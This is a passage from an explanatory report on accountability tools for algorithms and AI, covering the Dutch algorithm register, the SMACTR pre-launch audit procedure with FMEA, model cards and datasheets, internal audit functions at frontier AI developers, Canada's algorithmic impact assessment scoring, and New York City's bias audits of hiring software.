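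It also depends on their willingness to register, since no Dutch law obliges them to. In December 2024, a group of civil society organisations said in Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) that the promise of a complete register in 2025 was unattainable. Parliament then asked whether registration should become compulsory. In September 2025, the interior ministry replied that a legal duty was not appropriate for the time being (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). It noted that the register had grown from 675 entries in January to about 1,000, and that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year. The EU AI Act separately requires certain high-risk systems to be registered.

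According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard*, the register held 1,450 descriptions by 5 June 2026, and 513 organisations had joined. There is no reliable count of all the algorithms in use, so the share that is registered is unknown. The only firm comparison comes from the Court of Audit, which found in 2024 that 5% of the AI systems it had counted were in the register.

Coverage is also uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45, while Alkmaar and Dordrecht had joined but published none. Residents cannot tell whether a city with no entries uses no algorithms worth listing or has failed to list them. Central government has gaps too. According to a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a search at the Netherlands Enterprise Agency had identified 38 algorithms, of which the agency had published nine.

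The ministry has asked the government's internal auditors to test whether the entries are accurate and complete, and wants to turn its guidance on algorithms into a standard that independent auditors can use. This would address the register's main weakness, provided the auditors can examine the systems as well as the entries. According to the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën), the tax authority had meanwhile identified 84 algorithms with a significant impact on people and dealt with 39 of them. The ministry planned to finish the tax authority's entries in 2025 and those of the agency that now pays childcare benefits in 2026.

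## A procedure for internal audit before launch

An internal audit can examine an AI system while its developers can still change or abandon it. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out an audit procedure called SMACTR, after the initials of its five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. Most of the team worked at Google. Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a body for sharing good practice whose partners include Google.

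The auditors compare a system with the company's declared ethical principles, which ordinary quality checks do not cover. A model can pass every engineering test and still treat some people badly, just as a power station can run reliably for years while polluting its surroundings. The procedure takes most of its tools from industries with a longer history of documented safety work. Checklists and failure analysis come from aerospace, the file recording a product's design history from medical devices, and the auditor's free access to people and records from finance.

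### The five stages

| Stage | Who acts | Main documents | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team supplies its plan and the company's principles. Auditors and an ethics board review them | Ethical review, social impact assessment | Whether the use fits the principles, and where to look for harm |
| Mapping | Auditors interview engineers and managers | List of who did what, map of the system, interview report, first list of possible failures | What to test first |
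| Artefact collection | The product team hands over its records, and auditors look for gaps | Checklist, model cards, datasheets | Whether the audit can go ahead |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of ethical risks | Which risks matter most |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers agree on remedies, and management decides | Plan for reducing risks, design history file, summary report | Whether to launch, change or drop the product |

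The procedure does not cover how a company chooses which systems to audit.

### A photo booth that waits for a smile

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with a fictional consultancy, Company X. One of its clients wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. Company X has five principles, including fairness and privacy.

During scoping, the auditors ask whom the booth will affect and study similar products, even though the possible harm looks small (a customer might be annoyed or go without a picture). The ethics board should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

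During mapping, the auditors realise that some customers will not smile in the way the model is built to detect. They may be autistic, come from a culture where people look serious in photographs, or want a solemn portrait. The booth excludes them by design, however accurate the model is. The auditors also interview the staff, because decisions that each seem sensible to the person making them can together cause a failure.

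Next, the auditors collect the documents, which include a warning that someone could misuse the model by treating a smile as proof of happiness. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or require the product team to write it. A document written this late helps the audit, but it is weaker evidence than one written when the work was done.

In the testing stage, the auditors feed the model pictures chosen to confuse it and find that it works less well for some under-represented groups, which threatens the fairness principle. The booth also handles images of faces, which threatens privacy. The auditors rate each risk as high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity.

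In the reflection stage, the engineers could retrain the model on more varied faces. Company X could also leave the automatic trigger off until the customer turns it on, and explain on the screen how it stores the pictures. With these changes, the company could approve the booth. The trigger setting probably helps most, because retraining the model doesn't help customers who don't smile.

Company X's other client wants a tool that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The auditors' findings may stall or end this project, but Raji and colleagues do not say how serious the findings must be to do so. The procedure also leaves each company to decide how close a model's error rates for different groups must be.

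### Failure modes and effects analysis

The first list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers developed for military equipment in the mid-twentieth century. A team lists the ways a product could fail, the cause and effect of each failure, and how someone would notice it. The team then scores the failures to decide which to tackle first. Northwestern University's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a baby monitor whose plastic housing might break and leave sharp edges. A severity of 3 and a frequency of 1 give a score of 3, and the remedy is to inspect the housing before packaging.

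Many companies add a third factor, detection. SafetyCulture's *PFMEA Template Sample Report* (2023) multiplies severity, occurrence and detection, each scored from 1 to 10, to get a risk priority number. A high detection score usually means the failure is hard to notice in time.

The table applies this formula to the photo booth. All the numbers are invented.

| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk number | After changes |
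|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth never fires for customers who don't smile as expected | 5 | 6 | 7 | 210 | 70 |
| Stored pictures of faces leak | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 | 72 |
| Booth misses men's smiles more often than women's | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 | 24 |
| Booth fires before the customer is ready | 2 | 7 | 2 | 28 | 12 |

The last column assumes that Company X leaves the trigger off by default and deletes pictures after printing them. Both measures make failures rarer, so only the occurrence scores change. In the top row, occurrence falls from 6 to 2, which gives 5 × 2 × 7 = 70. The leak is now the largest risk. In a short guide for engineers, Moore, Weber and colleagues also recalculate the number after a fix. They expect severity to stay the same unless the fix eliminates the failure, and they regard better detection as the last option.

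The choice of formula affects the ranking. The chart that Raji and colleagues recommend uses only likelihood and severity. If Company X multiplied just those two scores, the leak would start in third place instead of second, because the difficulty of noticing it would no longer count.

Multiplying the scores can also hide a rare disaster. If the child abuse tool could cause a death, with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 1 and a detection score of 2, the result would be 20, which is less than the original score for a booth that fires too early. To prevent this, Moore and colleagues call for engineers to eliminate any failure with a severity of 9 or 10.

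Deciding what counts as a failure is also difficult. The Indian standard *IS 15550:2005* (2005) defines a potential failure by what customers need, want and expect. If a tool screens families for child abuse, the customer is a welfare agency, not the families. A team that applied the definition literally could leave out the worst failures, so the social impact assessment has to include those families.

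### Model cards

A model card is a document of one or two pages that accompanies a trained model and describes what it is for and how well it works. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, propose nine sections:

- Model details: who developed the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the planned uses and users, and uses for which the model is unsuitable.
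- Factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance.
- Metrics: the measures and cut-off scores, and the reasons for choosing them.
- Evaluation data: the data used for testing, and why the developers chose them.
- Training data: the same information where possible, or at least how the data are distributed across groups.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
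- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms, and what the developers did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know, such as groups missing from the tests.

Combinations of groups matter because separate averages can conceal a problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A model can likewise have acceptable results for women and for Black people while failing Black women.

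The audit example reuses a card that Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a smile detector trained on photographs of celebrities. The model missed men's smiles more often than women's. When it classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. According to the card, the model is meant particularly for younger audiences and is unsuitable for detecting emotions. The card also says that the test data did not record skin type. If the client planned to hire out its booths for weddings, where many guests are older, an auditor could object based on the card alone.

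A model card describes only one version of a model. Mitchell and colleagues compared versions 1 and 5 of a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. A company that kept the old card would misinform its users, so each release needs a new one.

### Datasheets

A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. In electronics, even the simplest component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results, and Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, recommend the same for the data used in machine learning. Their questions fall into seven groups:

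- Motivation: who created the dataset, for what purpose and with whose money.
- Composition: what it contains, what is missing, which groups of people appear in it, and whether anyone could identify them.
- Collection: how and when the creators obtained the data, what they paid the workers, and whether the people described in the data knew and consented.
- Preparation: how they cleaned and labelled the data, and whether they kept the originals.
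- Uses: what others have done with the dataset, and what nobody should do with it.
- Distribution: who may have it, and under what licence.
- Maintenance: who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

Dataset creators should read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues oppose generating the answers automatically because they want people to think about them.

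The datasheet questions were tested with product teams at two large American technology companies and revised as a result. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions in a separate section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections. Lawyers advised replacing direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. The wording also discourages yes-or-no answers, which is an advantage over ALTAI. A datasheet would have required the hospital with the double-booking system to describe how patients came to be recorded as absent.

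An auditor has to check at least some entries in the model card and datasheet against the model and the data, because neither document proves its own contents. Mitchell and colleagues admit that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. A company may also keep its training data secret, and a team that copied its data from websites may not know whom the data describe.

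Datasheets and model cards have both spread widely. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each and notes that Hugging Face has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that companies require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to their registries. There is less evidence that these documents make systems safer. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that they had a moderate effect on downloads, which measure popularity rather than safety.

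### Auditors on the payroll

Raji and colleagues propose a method but do not measure its effect. Company X is fictional, and they did not compare products that went through the five stages with products that did not. They knew of no earlier use of FMEA on the ethical risks of AI products at this scale. They point to aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, where internal audits have helped control risk. But companies in those industries also face regulators, so it is hard to tell how much internal audits would achieve alone.

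The auditors depend on the company for their pay, as any internal team does, and the company also writes the principles they apply. Managers receive the findings and can launch the product anyway, since the procedure gives auditors no veto. Managers at the Dutch benefits department similarly disregarded Sandra Palmen's memo. An audit report would at least leave a dated record of the warning that a court or parliament could find later.

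The main reply is that only insiders can act before launch. Outside auditors usually start work after a system is already in use, and they rarely see the training data or unfinished versions. This is a good reason to have internal auditors, but it doesn't justify relying on them alone. Raji and colleagues also regard internal audits as a complement to external ones.

The reply is also less true than it was in 2020. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) mentions that METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models, reviewed OpenAI's methods for evaluating its gpt-oss-120b model before release. METR worked from documents and did not have access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves.

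### An audit function that answers to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". Many AI researchers use the term for any audit by a company's own staff, which includes SMACTR. In corporate governance, it means a permanent team that checks whether the company's risk management works. This team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. Such teams are standard in banks and listed companies, but in 2024 no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) appeared to have one.

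Schuett describes the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing the work. The people who build and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as compliance form the second line, which supports and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and takes no part in operations. It exists because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells the board how far to trust that account. Employees could also take concerns to the audit team.

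This arrangement addresses the weakness of SMACTR, because the findings reach people who can replace the managers. In Bovens's terms, the board is a forum that can impose consequences. But senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and a board may have less power than it appears to. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information. Some of them had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. Schuett doubts that anyone can say whether internal audit would have changed the outcome.

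Research on other industries associates internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, although this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier developer could set up an internal audit function. The chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it. In their sample plan, auditors spend 100 days on the company's tests for dangerous hacking abilities, 100 on the filters that block harmful answers, and 80 on incident response.

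The audits cover the model, the systems around it and the people who govern it, because checking only one of these can mislead. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but had not fixed known security flaws. An auditor who read only the policies would have missed those flaws.

High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between audits. They suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance, which changes slowly, and adding automated checks and quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

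One recommended arrangement is an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. A wholly internal team keeps secrets inside the company, but outsiders may see it as the company assessing itself, and auditors recruited from the safety team could end up judging controls they designed. A wholly external team looks more independent but needs access to material that thieves or hostile states would want. Secure rooms and time limits reduce this risk. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion, and explain what they could not examine.

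### Evidence and control tests

Gomez and colleagues list the evidence that auditors need at each stage of a model's life, and pair it with control tests, which check whether a rule works in practice. Their examples include:

- Governance: read the company's safety framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, and look for cases where it stopped or materially changed a launch. Read the unredacted board minutes to see whether any launch went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns.
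- Data: trace a worrying output back to its source in the training data, and check why the filters let it through.
- Development: compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the model the company tested is the one it released.
- Before launch: read the full reports of staff who attacked the model, and check that engineers fixed the underlying weakness and did not just block the particular prompts.
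- After launch: check whether each incident led to a change in the model, the controls or the policy.

The fingerprint test would expose the missing identifier that Azarang found in a software release.

The most revealing test on the list is to look for a launch that the framework changed. A policy that has never delayed or altered a product may have no influence. Finding no such launch is not proof of this, because the company may have built only models well within its limits, or engineers may have fixed problems before the formal decision. One minor delay would also be weak evidence that the policy has influence. The auditor therefore needs the minutes too, because a launch that went ahead over a written objection is harder for the company to explain. At the Dutch benefits department, a search for overruled objections would have turned up Palmen's memo, and an auditor with direct access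 to someone above her superiors could have passed it on in 2017.

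## Canada's impact assessment for automated government decisions

Canada's federal departments must assess an automated system before using it to make or support decisions about people, and must publish the result. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees the federal administration, set this rule in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and became binding a year later. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a score. If the score is high, the department must bring in outside experts or leave the final decision to a human, whereas completing an ALTAI creates no obligations.

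The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, so a few if-then rules can count, as can machine learning. The Directive covers only administrative decisions, which officials make under legal powers and which affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as deciding who may enter Canada, appointing a public servant and opening an investigation into someone's conduct.

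Responsibility normally lies with the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, and the form records that person's name.

### The questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The table shows the six risk areas, with sample questions from the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The last column gives made-up scores for software that sorts visitor visa applications, approves the simple ones and passes the rest to officers.

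| Risk area | Sample question, in short | Maximum | Visa software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Is this an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | 22 | 13 |
| System | Who developed the system? | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Will the process be difficult to explain? | 15 | 6 |
| Decision | Does the decision concern health, benefits, immigration or another listed field? | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | Can the effects of the decision be reversed? | 52 | 29 |
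| Data | Does the system use personal information? | 55 | 34 |
| Total | | 169 | 98 |

The questions about data carry slightly more points than the questions about how the decision affects people. Some of the data questions also concern harm, such as one on bias in the training data, but others cover the security classification of the data or connections to other computer systems.

Other questions cover discrimination of the kind found in the Dutch childcare model. A department must state whether its algorithm considers protected characteristics and, if so, explain why. It must also state whether it has checked for variables that could stand in for them.

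Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for safeguards it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department that knows little about its system could get a lower risk score than one that has investigated it.

### From score to level

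The department divides its score by 169. A result of up to 25% puts the system at Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% at Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% at Level III (high) and above 75% at Level IV (very high).

A department can subtract 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77.

The visa software has 98 of a possible 169 risk points, or 58%, which would put it at Level III. If the department also has 63 mitigation points, or 82% of the maximum, it can reduce the risk score by 15%, to 83.3. This is 49% of the possible risk points, so the software drops to Level II.

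Suppose someone notices that the software keeps no proper audit trail, and the department changes its answer to the audit trail question from yes to no. If that answer was worth two points, the mitigation score falls to 61, or 79%. The department loses the entire deduction, and the software goes back to Level III.

Any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 can switch between these two levels in the same way. Departments with systems in this range have a strong incentive to raise the mitigation score from 61 to 62, whereas raising it from 20 to 60 would not change the level. The deduction can lower a system by at most one level.

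The level determines the department's duties. These are the main ones in the April 2023 text:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
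| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Peer reviewers can come from universities, government bodies, non-governmental organisations or private contractors. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

For the visa software, the missing audit trail would most affect who makes the final decision. At Level II the software could approve a visa by itself, but at Level III an officer would have to make every final decision. The department would also have to publish a description of how the software works, though it would still need only one peer reviewer.

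How a department must explain decisions depends on the system's impact. For systems with the least impact, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. For higher-impact systems, it has to explain each refusal in plain language to the person concerned.

Some duties apply at every level. Departments have to test the data and the model for bias before launch, keep the data traceable, document the system's decisions and tell people how to challenge them. If the software belongs to a supplier, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it.

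### Publication and repetition

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the result can still influence the system, and again before launch, to check that the answers match what the team built. It publishes the second version on the government's open data portal in English and French. For systems at Level II or above, it must also publish the peer review or a plain-language summary of it before launch. Once the system is running, the department reports on how well the system meets the programme's objectives.

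The department must review the assessment on a schedule it chooses, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems and for those that affect many people. Only a new assessment can lower a system's level, even when the system has new safeguards.

### Amendments since 2019

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists three rounds of amendments, in April 2021, April 2023 and June 2025. The 2021 text called for a review every six months, but that schedule proved hard to meet, and since 2023 the interval has been two years.

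The 2023 amendments made the largest change to timing. In consultations in 2022, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed requiring departments to release assessments and complete peer reviews before launch, which suggests that some had been doing so afterwards. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the amendments adopted this rule and extended the Directive to internal services, and so to decisions about the government's own employees. They also added duties on bias testing and data governance.

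The 2025 amendments aimed to increase transparency, improve testing and make senior officials more accountable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from November of that year, proposed that departments test for accuracy as well as bias. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where a human overruled the system, and use these records to correct problems. The records would also help an auditor see how the system performs in daily use.

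The questionnaire has also grown since an earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which had 51 risk questions worth 126 points. A system with 30 points would have scored 24% on that version but scores 18% on the current one, so points from old and new assessments are not directly comparable.

Button, a company that sells AI services to governments, reports in its guide *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* that systems departments had built or bought before 24 June 2025 had to comply by 24 June 2026. It also reports that deputy ministers now have to approve Level II systems as well as Level III ones.

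### A real visa system

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary resident visa applications from abroad and automatically find some applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether these applicants are admissible, and only officers can refuse anyone. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the published assessment and peer review with about 3,200 posts from immigration forums on Reddit.

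The assessment placed the system at Level II. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software automates only favourable findings. But speeding up some applications can leave others waiting longer, and delays can harm applicants. In one post, a pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth after the department had refused them visas. In another, an applicant described the official processing time rising from about 210 days to more than 390.

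The posts show that people experience a visa decision as more serious than the form indicates. However, they do not show that the software caused any delay or refusal, and only about 5% of them fell into the groups specific to this kind of visa. The 2025 question list partly addresses this problem with a question on whether being left out of the tool's use could harm someone.

The peer review was more informative about the model. Reviewers at the National Research Council, a federal research organisation, identified it as a decision tree, praised its transparency and suggested trying more complex models such as neural networks. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. This was a good use of peer review because it put the reasons for choosing the model on record. However, the reviewers focused on the modelling and said little about how officers make decisions.

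The assessment itself was less detailed. Das and colleagues found that only nine of its 65 risk questions called for a long answer. It mentioned bias tests, audit trails and logs of overruled decisions, but repeatedly noted that many of these documents were not public. Readers can learn that the department has a process for testing bias, but not what the tests found.

Officers do not see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, so that these will not influence their judgement. But this also makes it hard for them to notice a mistake in the sorting, as it was for the Dutch officials.

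*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) similarly criticizes the assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment contained little about why the tool might cause harm and relied on subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high. The 2025 update added more detailed questions and more room for explanation, including a description of the model and the reasons for choosing it. These changes should help if departments answer in detail.

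### How many systems have an assessment

The government published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems at 42 institutions and classed 86% of them as internal. The register includes translation and research tools that make no administrative decisions, so a registered system without a published assessment is not necessarily a breach. Internal systems are not automatically exempt, because a tool that only officials use may still help them decide whether to grant a benefit.

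Measuring compliance would require identifying which of the 409 systems support administrative decisions and then looking for an assessment of each. The register's descriptions are a poor basis for identifying them because, as Das and colleagues found, they contain little information about the human judgement involved. The government also compiled the register partly from published assessments, parliamentary answers and information requests, so a system that nobody had assessed or asked about could be missing from the register too.

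The 2023 amendments gave existing systems until April 2024 to meet new requirements on bias testing, peer review and explanations, so a department could lawfully run a system for a year or more before meeting them. Such transition periods are normal, but for these systems the checks came after people had already received decisions.

### Departments score themselves

The same department builds or buys the system, answers the questions and must meet the extra requirements that come with a high score. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, a system that helps manage employment insurance work scored 30 risk points. This placed it at Level I, which required no peer review or public notice. Nothing suggests that the score was wrong, but the Directive did not require an outside expert to check it.

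Departments must be ready to produce evidence for their answers, the Secretariat oversees compliance, and publication lets anyone challenge a score. The 2024 draft would have peer reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system, which would catch some errors at Level II and above. It would not catch a Level II system that a department had wrongly scored at Level I, because Level I systems get no peer review. The Secretariat could close this gap by checking a random sample of Level I assessments.

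Peer reviewers may also lack independence, because the department selects them and may hire a contractor. This arrangement worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat. A Government of Canada guide from January 2025 sets out a standard process and roles for these reviews, which should make them more consistent.

It is also unclear what counts as good enough. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Directive, told members of parliament that departments had looked for standards to meet but nobody had developed them (openparliament.ca). A department can therefore truthfully report that it tested for bias even if an expert would consider the test useless.

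Enforcement stays within government. The 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to impose any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. This makes the Board a forum in Bovens's sense, although its members are ministers from the same government. The 2024 draft left out the section on consequences.

### Systems outside the Directive

The Directive does not apply to provinces, cities, systems still in testing, or bodies that answer to Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. According to Button, the largest gap is the Canada Revenue Agency, one of the country's biggest users of automated decisions. This omission is unfortunate because a tax agency caused the Dutch scandal. Agencies may adopt the Directive voluntarily by agreement with the Secretariat.

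The Directive also applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files into short summaries. Lawyers complained that officers relied on the summaries and sent out generic refusals. The department replied that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. The Directive could still apply to such a tool, since its definition includes any technology that assists an official's judgement, but Chinook may be exempt because it was in use before the cutoff date.

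The government defends the Directive's scope by saying that it already protects both the public and federal employees, whether a system decides alone or only assists, and that other rules govern the remaining uses of AI. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), which prepared the minister for questions in parliament that June, suggested pointing to the AI register when asked about transparency. People can learn from the register that an exempt system exists, but the register does not require the agency to test the system for bias or explain a refusal.

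## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city enacted the law in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Unlike Canada's Directive, it applies to private companies and requires an outsider to do the calculations. But the calculations cover only race and sex, and each employer decides whether the law applies to its software.

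### What an employer has to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar statistical techniques to help decide whom to hire or promote. The software may score applicants, rank them, sort them into types or recommend some of them for interview. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the main duties:

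- Before using a tool, and every year after that, the employer needs a bias audit by someone who neither works for nor has a financial interest in the employer or the software's vendor.
- The employer posts a summary on the jobs section of its website. It gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The summary stays up for at least six months after the tool's last use.
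- At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer notifies candidates who live in the city. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job posting, so the total fine for a breach is unclear.

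The employer is responsible for the audit even if it rents the software. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, allows the vendor to arrange an audit but does not hold the vendor responsible for it. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. The rule gives the duty to the party that knows least about the model. Neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's system and training data.

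A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that chooses whom to interview by giving a software score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's reading of the CV 60% needs no audit, but it would need one if it reversed the weights. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and an applicant cannot check which weights a company uses.

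### Two impact ratios

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares a group's success rate with that of the most successful group. The formula depends on what the tool does.

- For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward.
- For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants.

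In both cases, the impact ratio is the group's rate divided by the highest rate among the groups. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

The table applies both formulas to 1,000 invented applicants. Software scores all of them, and the 100 with the highest scores get an interview.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
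|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Scored above the median | 312 (52%) | 188 (47%) | 47 ÷ 52 = 0.90 |
| Invited to interview | 72 (12%) | 28 (7%) | 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58 |

American regulators have long judged such figures by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A lower ratio does not prove illegal discrimination, since an employer may be able to show that the criterion is relevant to the job, and a higher ratio does not rule discrimination out.

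By this standard, the scoring rates look acceptable but the interview rates do not. The published figure depends on how the software works. If the software picks the 100 people itself, the auditor must report 0.58. If it only produces scores and the employer chooses the cut-off, the rule requires only the 0.90, even though the same women miss out on interviews. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call the median unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds, and they recommend measuring the gap between groups across the full range of scores.

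Small groups also produce unstable impact ratios. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, but one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they still report its size and rate. The women in the example made up less than 1%. The exemption is statistically reasonable, but it mostly removes indigenous people from the results. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, auditors used it to omit a fifth of all impact ratios.

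### What the ratios leave out

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and DCWP confirms that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer with a ratio of 0.58 could publish it and keep using the software without breaking the law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the New York City Commission on Human Rights, rather than DCWP, enforces the city's.

The audit also does not cover age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes this partly to industry lobbying while the city was drafting the rule. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case about algorithmic hiring, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants but could still have shown perfect ratios in a Local Law 144 audit.

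Many applicants do not state their race or sex. The auditor has to report how many, but DCWP does not allow the auditor to infer the missing details, for example with software. Suppose another 100 people applied to the invented employer without giving their sex. If all of them were women who scored below the median, the women's scoring rate would be 188 out of 500, or 37.6%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.72. If all were women who scored above it, the ratio would rise to 1.11. This method, which Gerchick and colleagues use, holds the men's rate fixed and assumes that all the missing people belong to one group. That assumption is unlikely to be true, but the range of results shows how little a published ratio of 0.90 establishes when many answers are missing.

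Finally, an auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. For example, the tool might select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at a large retailer, but 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at a small law firm. The law firm's ratio is 0.50. In the pooled data, the tool selects 49% of men and 47% of women, and the ratio is 0.96. The law firm may publish this pooled ratio as long as it contributed its own data. Pooling helps employers with too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, but someone applying to the law firm learns almost nothing about the firm from the result.

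### A search of 391 employers

About four months after enforcement of the law began, Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students investigated a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether they had missed anything, which turned up two more audits.

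| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students found the search frustrating and often gave up after clicking through 17 pages or more. Some audits were in website footers and others among privacy notices and diversity statements.

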